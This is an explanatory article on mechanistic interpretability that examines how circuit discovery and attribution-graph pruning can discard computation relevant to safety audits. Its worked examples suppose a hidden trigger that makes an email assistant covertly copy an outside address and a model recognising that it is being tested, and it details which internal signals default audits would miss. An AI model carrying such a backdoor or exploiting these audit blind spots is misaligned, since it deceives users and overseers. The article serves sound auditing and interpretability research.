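# Can pruning for output relevance discard the safety-relevant parts of a computation?

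## What do circuits and attribution graphs keep, and what might they leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal activity and learned parameters produce its outputs. A large language model has far too many internal parts for a person to follow at once, so researchers tend to pick one output, such as the next word after a given sentence, keep the parts that most affect it, and remove the rest. They call this pruning. The remaining parts form a circuit or, in a newer form, an attribution graph.

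Pruning makes an explanation short enough to read, but what it removes as irrelevant depends on which output was chosen. This is awkward for safety work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. One is finding intentions that do not show in a model's outputs. Another is verifying that a model lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Either task may depend on a part of the network that has no effect on the output under study.

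### How a transformer gets from text to an output

The models are transformers, the design behind most current AI assistants. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the residual stream, a running record at each token position that later parts of the model read and add to. The model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information from a name near the beginning. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately, often adding stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more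 likely it is to come next.

Because each part adds its result to the stream, the stream after layer ℓ is a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, and writing h₀ for the input tokens' own numbers:

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The sum makes pruning feasible because a researcher can remove one term, run the rest of the model, and see how the logits change. But the terms are not independent. Later parts of the model use the outputs of earlier parts, so removing one term can change later ones.

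Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and single neurons are hardly better, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead work with features, which are directions or learned units inside the model that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as a place or a tone of voice. They find features by training a second, simpler network on the model's activity. One such network, a transcoder, takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using only a few active features at a time, so that it can replace the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

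### Reading activity and interfering with it

The simplest way to look for a concept inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's activations. A good probe shows that the information is there, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. In steering, they add or subtract a direction in the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In ablation, they switch a component off or replace its activity with a neutral value.

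The choice of neutral replacement value matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average value. So they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This erases which name the head is passing on, since that varies across the sentences, but preserves the fact that it is passing on a name, since that stays constant.

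Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three passes through the model: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on a version altered to remove the relevant cue, and a third run that repeats one of these with a single component's activity copied in from the other. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore it.

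Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that Barez and colleagues describe, scores a connection by multiplying the output's sensitivity to that connection by the difference in the connection's activity between the clean and corrupted runs. If the activity is the same in both runs, the score is zero, however sensitive the output is to the connection. The method could therefore miss computation that matters for safety. For example, if a model recognises both prompts in a pair as exam questions, the connections that carry that recognition may be equally active in both runs and so score zero.

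### What makes a circuit a good one

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the result, and most later work has kept some version of them. They measure performance, F, as the average logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The full model, M, had an F of 3.56.

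Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit C, running alone, reproduces the output of the full model M. The performance gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. For the 26-head circuit it was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts that matter. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing the same set of parts K from both the circuit C and the full model M, then comparing the results, can reveal the missing pathway. If the circuit is complete, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small for every choice of K inside C. In the two-pathway example, removing the known pathway leaves nothing in the circuit, but the full model can still produce the answer.

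The remaining criterion is minimality, which means that every part of the circuit should make a real difference, at least once some other set of parts is removed.

The 26-head circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. A cruder circuit that left out two whole classes of heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, yet random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete. How closely a circuit matched the model's output therefore didn't indicate how much of the mechanism it contained.

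That would be a minor point if researchers searched for circuits with completeness in view. Mostly they do not. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the standard problem as an optimisation:

choose C to minimise the average of D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃) ), subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c

G is the full set of connections and C is the circuit. The two p's are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible next token y, for a prompt x and its corrupted version x̃. D measures how far apart these two probability distributions are, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The constraint requires the circuit to leave out at least a fraction c of the connections. The formula therefore accounts for faithfulness and size, but not completeness. A spare pathway makes the circuit larger without improving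 its faithfulness, so a search that solves the problem well should drop it.

Even a circuit that passed the completeness test would be complete only for the prompts included in the average. A pathway active only on other kinds of prompts would not affect either side of the comparison. Scores also depend on the method used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports several checks side by side because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

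### From hand-traced circuits to attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. They started at the logits, looked for the heads that directly affected them, then for the heads that affected those, and worked back to the input. This is slow, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works from the output towards the input, replacing the activity on one connection at a time with activity from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers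 had found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their search systematically misses "negative" components, those that push against the right answer, because it optimises a single measure. In the Mary-and-John task, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, and it recovered none when the measure was the logit difference.

Later methods search faster but have the same aim. Edge attribution patching scores all connections at once. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning learns by gradient descent which connections to cut. In a model of 13 billion parameters, it found circuits that kept 0.04% of the connections and matched the full model's performance on a logic task. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on a simple copying task, across five models and several bands of word frequency. The circuits differed in their connections but were largely interchangeable in what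 they did. They explain this by proposing that a model often has several routes to the same result and a greedy search has to keep one of them. If so, a connection's absence from a published circuit is weak evidence that the connection does nothing.

Ameisen and colleagues changed the units of circuit analysis in 2025 when they introduced attribution graphs. They replace the MLP layers with a transcoder and draw a graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and "error nodes", which represent activity the features don't reconstruct. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues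 from five organisations call such graphs "execution traces" in a 2025 review, because they can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a stricter test for removal. The method splits a network's weights into small pieces and requires the output to be preserved when an adversary chooses which supposedly unneeded pieces to ablate, and by how much. This is harder to satisfy than removing everything outside the circuit at once. So far the method has been applied to a tiny four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and the test is still run on each input separately.

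### Four computations that could go missing

Most of what pruning removes from an explanation is irrelevant, such as the machinery for French grammar in an account of adding 57 and 39. Removing four other kinds of computation is more worrying.

- A dormant trigger: an email assistant drafts ordinary messages, but copies in an outside address whenever a certain project name appears.
- Recognition of a test: a model sorting invoices registers that the company is fictional and the sums suspiciously round, and sorts them correctly, as it would have done anyway.
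- A suppressed alternative: a question about Michael Jordan gets an answer because features for a familiar name hold down the features for "can't answer". With the invented name Michael Batkin, nothing holds them down.
- A backup component: in the Mary-and-John task, some heads take over the copying of the name only after the usual heads are gone.

An analysis can miss such a computation in three ways, which call for different remedies.

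Some information is missing from an attribution graph because the method never represented it. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they build a graph, so the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did. Activity that the transcoder fails to capture appears only as error nodes, which have no interpretation. Suppressed alternatives are also missing. The transcoder may well have a feature for "can't answer", but by default the graph includes only active features, so it omits that feature when it is successfully suppressed. Keeping more of the graph would not recover any of this information. Recovering it requires better features, an account of attention, or a researcher who already suspects which inactive feature to add.

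**The method represented the part and then pruned it.** ACDC starts from the whole model, so its graph initially includes any backup head. Cutting that head's connections barely changes the output while the main heads are working, so the search discards them. A feature for "this is a test" can be pruned for the same reason if it is active but contributes little to the chosen token. In these cases, pruning for output relevance causes the omission, and a lower threshold or a different target output could restore the missing part.

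**The input may not activate the mechanism.** The email assistant's trigger is inactive on a prompt without the project name, so no threshold will reveal it there. Wang and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem. When they added a sentence to their prompts so that both names appeared twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the ordinary prompts. Some heads already in their circuit were now attending to the second mention of the right name, which could not happen in the sentences used to find the circuit.

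## How does an attribution graph decide what to remove?

Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph with a short algorithm. It scores every node by its influence on the output, adds up the scores from the highest down, and discards the nodes left over once the total reaches a threshold. This removes about nine-tenths of the nodes before a researcher opens the graph.

### Scoring the nodes

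The algorithm works on a local replacement model, which is the network rebuilt for one prompt with cross-layer transcoder features in place of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The rebuilt network adds a fixed correction for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, and it keeps the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run. It therefore gives exactly the same output as the original network on that prompt.

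With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. The virtual weight, w(s → t), adds up every direct route from s to t, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. A source with an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of −0.5 contributes −2 to the target's input.

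The algorithm then drops the minus signs and divides each edge by the total going into the same target. Every edge becomes a share, so 0.05 means that the source supplies 5% of the target's input. Call the table of these shares A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains only direct effects, and many features work through other features, so the algorithm also adds up the longer routes:

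B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and so on. A route's strength is the product of the shares along it.

Suppose a feature supplies 0.02 of the input to the output token's logit. It also supplies 0.05 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.90 of the logit's input. The first feature's influence is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.065. More than two-thirds of that comes through the second feature, so a ranking by direct edges alone would understate the first feature's influence.

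A graph usually has several output nodes, one for each likely next token. The final score of a node s is therefore a weighted sum over the output tokens k, where p_k is the probability the model gave to each:

influence(s) = Σ p_k × B(k, s)

Because the ranking uses the absolute values of the weights, a feature that pushes against the chosen token scores as highly as one that pushes equally hard for it. The ranking therefore avoids ACDC's tendency to miss negative components. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would bring this problem back.

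### Making the cut

The algorithm ranks the nodes by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to about 80% of the total. It then ranks the edges between the kept nodes. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to about 98% of the total for those edges. If it keeps all the nodes in the example, the edge into the second feature scores 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

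The algorithm recalculates the shares using only the remaining nodes before it scores the edges. The shares going into each node add up to 1 again, so the pruned graph's edge weights don't show how much of that node's input was removed.

Ameisen and colleagues say the 80% means "80% of the explanation" only "very roughly speaking". One reason is that a node's score includes everything that passes through it, so a signal relayed by seven features in a row counts towards the total seven times. They found such a chain, made entirely of Copenhagen features, when they used ordinary transcoders to trace the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A long chain can take up much of the 80% and push a weaker, separate computation below the cutoff. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this problem because a single early feature can replace the whole chain.

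The published pseudocode ranks features, input tokens and error nodes together and exempts no nodes from pruning. Taken literally, it would delete the output nodes, which score zero because they influence nothing further, so a working implementation has to exempt them. Later studies differ in how they treat error nodes. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, ranks error nodes with the other nodes and counts how many survive pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, keeps all error nodes. An auditor has some reason to prefer keeping them all, because an error node marks a place where the features missed something, and pruning it removes that warning.

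### What the default thresholds cost

The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which is the proportion of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. After pruning, every removed node counts as unexplained. This score differs from completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense because calculating it requires no ablation.

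They give figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by only 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and lowers the score by 0.12. The lowest-ranked nodes each contribute very little, but the 181 nodes that the 0.95 setting keeps and the default leaves out together account for 0.17 of the score.

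Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. The same values, 80% and 98%, have since become a convention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of how language models plan ahead, uses them, and they are the command-line defaults in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs.

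Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tested how much the pruning threshold matters by pruning the same graphs at several settings. The strictest kept 60% of node influence and 95% of edge influence, and the loosest kept 90% and 99%, with the usual defaults in between. Of the edges in the loosest version, 2.5% survived at the strictest setting and 73% appeared in no other version. The stable edges were the heavier ones, which is reassuring. But when Parekh patched activity from one prompt into another, patching only the nodes kept at every setting produced just 57% of the effect of patching all the nodes kept by at least one setting. These experiments used short factual prompts and models with one or two billion parameters, so the proportions may well differ for other prompts and models.

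On long prompts, some features are left out before pruning begins. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, so computing the full graph soon takes too much computation. Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph outwards from the output, following the nodes that look most influential so far and counting the unexplored ones as errors. The default limit in *circuit-tracer* is 7,500 feature nodes. At a hundred features per token, a short paragraph of 75 tokens reaches that limit.

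A graph that the algorithm has pruned often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers prune it again by eye and publish diagrams of only the part they select. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as "this is a math problem", and they deliberately don't measure how much the diagrams still explain. They suggest automating this step by comparing related prompts and ignoring any feature that is active on all of them. That seems sensible for arithmetic but could be a serious mistake in an audit, because if every prompt in the set reads like a test, a "this is a test" feature will be active on all of them and will be ignored.

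### When one concept is spread over many features

The algorithm scores each feature separately, so it can remove a group of features that represent nearly the same thing even when their combined influence is large. Suppose three features account for 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 of the total influence, and ten near-duplicate features for "this looks like a test" account for 0.02 each. The top three add up to 0.80, so a threshold of 80% keeps them and drops the other ten, even though those ten together account for 0.20, twice as much as the third feature.

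If the transcoder had learned a single feature for the concept, with a share of 0.20, that feature would have ranked third. A rule that adds nodes until their combined share reaches 80% would have kept it and dropped the feature with 0.10. (The pseudocode is slightly stricter. It stops before the node that would cross 80%, so it would have dropped both.) The two cases differ only in how finely the transcoder divided the same model computation.

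This division is a known problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of what the model does, which an auditor wants, but it also tends to split each concept into more, smaller entries in the ranking.

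The usual response is to group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a graph for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one because only the initial D mattered. Grouping makes a graph much easier to read, but it happens after pruning has already removed the ten test features.

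Automated grouping also tends to happen after selection. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters units by the input words that drive them and the outputs they promote, but only units that have already passed a threshold. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also selects before it groups, though it keeps features until they account for 95% of cumulative influence. In the example, that would keep seven or eight of the ten, enough for a person or a clustering program to detect the theme.

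A 90% cut would keep five edges. Those five would appear only at the loosest of Parekh's three settings, so they would count as noise under Parekh's proposal to treat edges that survive fewer than half of the settings that way. The proposal is reasonable for a researcher who wants claims that don't depend on an arbitrary number. But it assumes that importance is concentrated in single edges, and feature splitting violates that assumption.

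The example's numbers are invented, and Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how often splitting pushes a whole concept below the threshold. Their acronym graph does show that splitting can be uneven. The role "say a word starting with D" was split across six features, while the corresponding role for a second letter A had only one.

### Do low scores mean small effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their influence scores on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, which supports counting indirect routes. The direct edge predicted the change better than the feature's activation did.

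They also tested the scores between pairs of features by ablating the first feature and checking whether its influence on the second predicted what happened to the second. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs combined a low influence with a large ablation effect, the combination that would make pruning by influence dangerous. This is fairly good evidence that most low-scoring features, taken one at a time, have little effect on the prompt in question.

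The evidence doesn't cover removing all the low-scoring features at once. Ablating one test feature out of ten would show a small effect and confirm its low score, but it wouldn't show what the ten do together. Backup components, which take over when something else fails, make ablation results even harder to interpret.

Some of the agreement is also built into the method. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during the ablations, as they do when building the graph, so the check can't detect a feature that mainly directs attention. They also point out that one feature's direct effect on another is almost bound to match the graph, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. Indirect effects are the real test, and they become less reliable with distance. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in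 similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over the following layers. A score that depends on a long route through the network therefore deserves less trust than one that depends on a short route.

### Outputs the model probably won't give

The influence score weights each output token by its probability, so contributing to an unlikely token adds little to a feature's score. Suppose the email assistant that copies in an outside address reaches the point where it could add that address, and the model gives a probability of 0.96 to ending the line and 0.01 to starting a second address. A feature that supplies 0.30 of the input to the unlikely token scores 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A feature that supplies only 0.01 of the input to the likely token scores 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096, over three times as much.

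In practice, the graph may leave out the unlikely token. By default, the library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces back from the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the email example, ending the line covers 95% by itself, so the graph would have one output node, and a feature that contributes only to the second address would score zero. But at a probability of 0.01, the assistant would still send about 10,000 copies to the wrong person if it reached this point in a million emails.

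An auditor who suspects the second address can easily correct this by making it the target output, because Hanna and colleagues let users trace any token or the difference between two logits. But an auditor couldn't tell from the default graph that this was worth doing.

The score is also tied to one position in the text. It measures a feature's influence on the next token only, so preparing something for three sentences later doesn't raise a feature's score.

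In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's computation goes into its less likely outputs. They tested ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, using a different kind of graph, whose edges are the vectors that attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream pass forward. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million of these edges when the input is 100 tokens long. Starting from the final state, they repeatedly added the available edge that carried the largest vector relative to the others entering the same node, and compared the subgraph's output with the full model's at 26 subgraph sizes.

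About 0.1% of the graph, or about 5,000 edges in the five-million-edge example, was enough to recover the most likely next token. At 1%, the subgraph recovered between 40% and 60% of the probability, and going further took roughly ten times as many edges. The small core lay mainly in early layers and varied little between passages. In one 14-billion-parameter model, a fifth of the components supplied 80% of its edges. Edges added beyond this core came increasingly from attention heads in later layers, and each changed the output slightly. Kervadec and colleagues interpret this as many fairly independent paths adding up, rather than a single, more tightly connected mechanism.

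A circuit that gets the top token right may therefore contain mostly general-purpose components and little that is specific to this prompt. Kervadec and colleagues warn that judging circuits by simplified task scores, while ignoring the rest of the distribution, can produce degenerate circuits.

Their percentages don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. They also chose edges by size rather than by causal effect, and a better search might need fewer. On the other hand, their measure of error is lenient towards rare outputs. It is the total variation distance:

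δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

P is the full model's probability for each token v, and P̂ is the subgraph's. If the subgraph gives no probability to a token that should have 0.001, spreads that share over other tokens, and is otherwise exact, δ is only 0.001. Kervadec and colleagues preferred this measure to the KL divergence partly because errors on improbable tokens can dominate the KL divergence. Their choice suits a study of ordinary text, but it means their figures probably understate how much of the network is needed to reproduce an output the model gives once in a thousand times.

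### Other ways to draw the line

Several later methods use a different rule for what to keep. Arora and colleagues keep each individual MLP neuron whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely tokens. With a fixed threshold, strong features don't use up the budget. Applied to influence shares, this threshold would keep all ten test features, which hold 2% each. If the concept were split across fifty features, each would hold 0.4% and all would be removed.

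*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes the connections between each pair of layers separately, so that large values in one part of the network don't cause small values in another to be removed. It then deletes everything that has no path to the final state at the last token, however strong it is. *DifFRACT* sets separate thresholds for a model's image and text streams, which guarantees that both streams appear in the result. Its default pruning is also much gentler, reducing the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10, and raises the average error by about four percentage points.

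Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, object to the assumption behind most rankings, that the importance of a group is the sum of its members' importance. Two features can each be weak alone and strong together. Their basic score multiplies the change in a feature's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by the output's sensitivity to what the feature writes. Like edge attribution patching, it gives zero to anything equally active in both runs. They then re-examine the features close to the cut-off, pairing each borderline feature b with eight features c that are safely inside the circuit:

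synergy(b, c) = M(b and c together) − M(b alone) − M(c alone)

M measures how much of the model's performance the features restore. A positive result means that the pair of features restores more of it together than separately, and this raises the borderline feature's rank.

One feature recovered this way, in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, responds to words starting with J. Its individual score was just below the cutoff, but it strengthened a later feature for given names. Together, the two features improved the model's handling of a name like "Jacob" more than their separate effects would predict.

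Ranking with synergy gives a modest overall gain. On the Mary-and-John task with 50 features, it lowered the average KL divergence from the full model from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The basic ranking needed about 75 features to match this. The gain is also small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of around 0.4 to 0.6. At 200 features, the two rankings gave the same averages. Even with synergy, the 50-feature circuits recovered only about a third of the models' preference for the right name.

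Chen and colleagues also give one of the better arguments for pruning heavily. To match 100 features picked by their basic score, they needed about 4,000 picked at random from those active on the prompt. They conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant. That is a fair conclusion for the task of choosing between two names, but the same features might matter for some other output.

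Synergy doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicate features. Two features that carry the same information usually achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects, so their synergy is negative. Chen and colleagues found negative synergy between the J feature and one that responds specifically to "Jacob". They count negative synergy as zero, so a redundant feature neither gains nor loses from it. They also pair borderline features only with features already in the circuit, not with each other. Ten weak copies of "this looks like a test" would therefore be left out unless they amplified a feature already in the circuit.

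## What is missing from the graph before any pruning?

Even an unpruned attribution graph omits the features a model has suppressed and the reasons its attention heads attended where they did. The graph's error nodes also have no interpretation.

### Features that another feature has switched off

Of the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 are active at each token, which is fewer than one in 100,000. The graph has no nodes for the rest. Leaving them out keeps the graph to a workable size, but it assumes that only active features matter to the model's response. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes false.

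Adding the inactive features back wouldn't help. An edge's weight scales with the source's activation, so an inactive feature's outgoing edges all have zero weight. Its influence on the output would also be zero, and pruning would remove it. An inactive feature matters because of what it would have done if it had been active, which the influence score doesn't measure. To find out why the feature is inactive, a researcher has to treat it as a target and look at its incoming edges.

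Suppose a feature turns on when its total input exceeds 2. The chat format contributes +6 and a familiar name contributes −5, so the total is 1 and the feature stays off. Without the familiar name, the total would be 6 and the feature would turn on. A default graph omits both the feature and the −5 edge that keeps it off.

Researchers on the same team at Anthropic traced a real case of this in Haiku. They prompted the model to name, in one word, the sport played by Michael Batkin, a made-up name. The model's reply was an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

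These "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so "can't answer" seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

When asked the same question about a famous person, Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features that are active by default. All of these "can't answer" features were either inactive or more weakly active than on the Batkin prompt. A default graph for "Basketball" can show how Jordan leads to basketball, but it leaves out any "can't answer" feature that was completely inhibited.

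The researchers then intervened on the circuit. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model refuse, and interesting effects generally required much stronger activations than the features had on the original prompts. The circuit seems real, but it is probably only part of the mechanism.

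It also helps explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't co-write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised the name without knowing the answer. Inhibiting them strongly enough produced a refusal. The error was that Haiku didn't apologise for not knowing, and a graph that explains only the title it gave is poorly suited to finding that.

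### How to find a feature that isn't there

The researchers found the known-entity circuit by comparing prompts. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so they have nodes in its graph. The features active on at least one prompt in the pair form a short list of candidates. A researcher can add these candidates to the Jordan graph as targets and trace the negative edges into them.

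But someone has to choose the right contrast first. A researcher would compare Jordan with Batkin only if they already suspected that familiarity matters. Comparing Jordan with a famous tennis player would reveal differences between basketball and tennis, but the "can't answer" features would probably be off for both. To find out whether a model suppressed an objection to a task, an auditor would need a similar task on which the model does object. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this reduces the method's main benefit, which is that researchers can explore a model without a hypothesis.

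*What is Missing?* (2026) deals with a related problem in classifiers, where a neuron can respond to the absence of a concept. Inputs from the neuron's own class don't contain the concept, so the usual attribution has nothing to highlight. The paper proposes calculating the attribution for that class on inputs from other classes, or on a varied sample. The concept then gets a negative score where it is present. In a language model, this might mean measuring what suppresses the "can't answer" feature across many unrelated prompts. The researcher would no longer need to guess the right pair of prompts, but would still need to know which feature to examine.

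Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating each active feature in turn and recording which inactive features switch on, since those were only "one ablation away" from being active. This search would need neither guess. In the numerical example, ablating the familiar-name feature raises the total input from 1 to 6 and reveals the suppressed feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention this search as a possibility and don't report trying it.

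Ablating the active features one at a time would take a manageable amount of compute. At 235 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has nearly 12,000 features to ablate. A more serious problem is that suppressors often come in groups. If two familiar-name features each contribute −5, removing one raises the total from −4 to only 1, and the suppressed feature stays off. The known-entity circuit has at least two kinds of suppressor, and feature splitting can divide each kind further. Testing every pair of features on the same prompt would take about 69 million runs.

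Ablation may also be too weak. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a feature to zero didn't change the output meaningfully, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They suspect their interventions capture the model's mechanisms only incompletely. A search based on ordinary ablation would therefore probably find some suppressed alternatives and miss others.

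### When inhibition does appear

A graph can show inhibition when the features at both ends of the edge are active. Whether the edge then survives pruning depends on how the algorithm treats negative values. Suppose an active feature has three inputs, of +6, −3 and +1. If the algorithm takes absolute values, their shares of the influence on that feature are 60%, 30% and 10%. If it sets negative values to zero, the shares are 86%, 0% and 14%. An inhibiting input with no other route to the output then scores zero, and pruning removes it from the graph.

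The published pseudocode takes absolute values, so it can keep the inhibitor. But the score then doesn't distinguish a feature that drives the output from one that opposes it, so the researcher has to check the signed edges.

Output tokens are easier to study than features in this respect, because a likely token gets a node whether or not the model outputs it. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features related to basketball have negative edges to "football", so the graph shows features for one answer suppressing another answer.

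The unpruned graph shows the suppression of a feature only if that feature stays active. If an inhibiting feature lowers another feature's activation from 10 to 3, the graph includes both features and the edge between them. If it lowers the activation from 10 to 0, the graph leaves out the suppressed feature and the edge.

Looking beyond a single prompt doesn't fully solve this. Ameisen and colleagues also study the virtual weights between features directly, without tying them to one input. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, and these are mostly noise, so they rescale each weight using how often the two features are active at once:

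adjusted weight(s → t) = w(s → t) × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large sample of text. If s always switches t off, then a_s × a_t is always zero and so is the adjusted weight, which makes a perfect suppressor look exactly like a meaningless connection. In a check of about 150 million tokens, large negative weights stood out among the connections between features that were never active together. Some of these may be real suppression and others noise, and they can't be told apart from the activity data alone. Lindsey and colleagues list how to find important suppressive edges among the field's open questions.

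### What attention moved, and why

An attention head determines which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A close match gives a high attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight.

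An attribution graph freezes the attention weights and traces only the information that attention copies. Freezing them is still common practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does it, and *DifFRACT* does the same for image-generation models.

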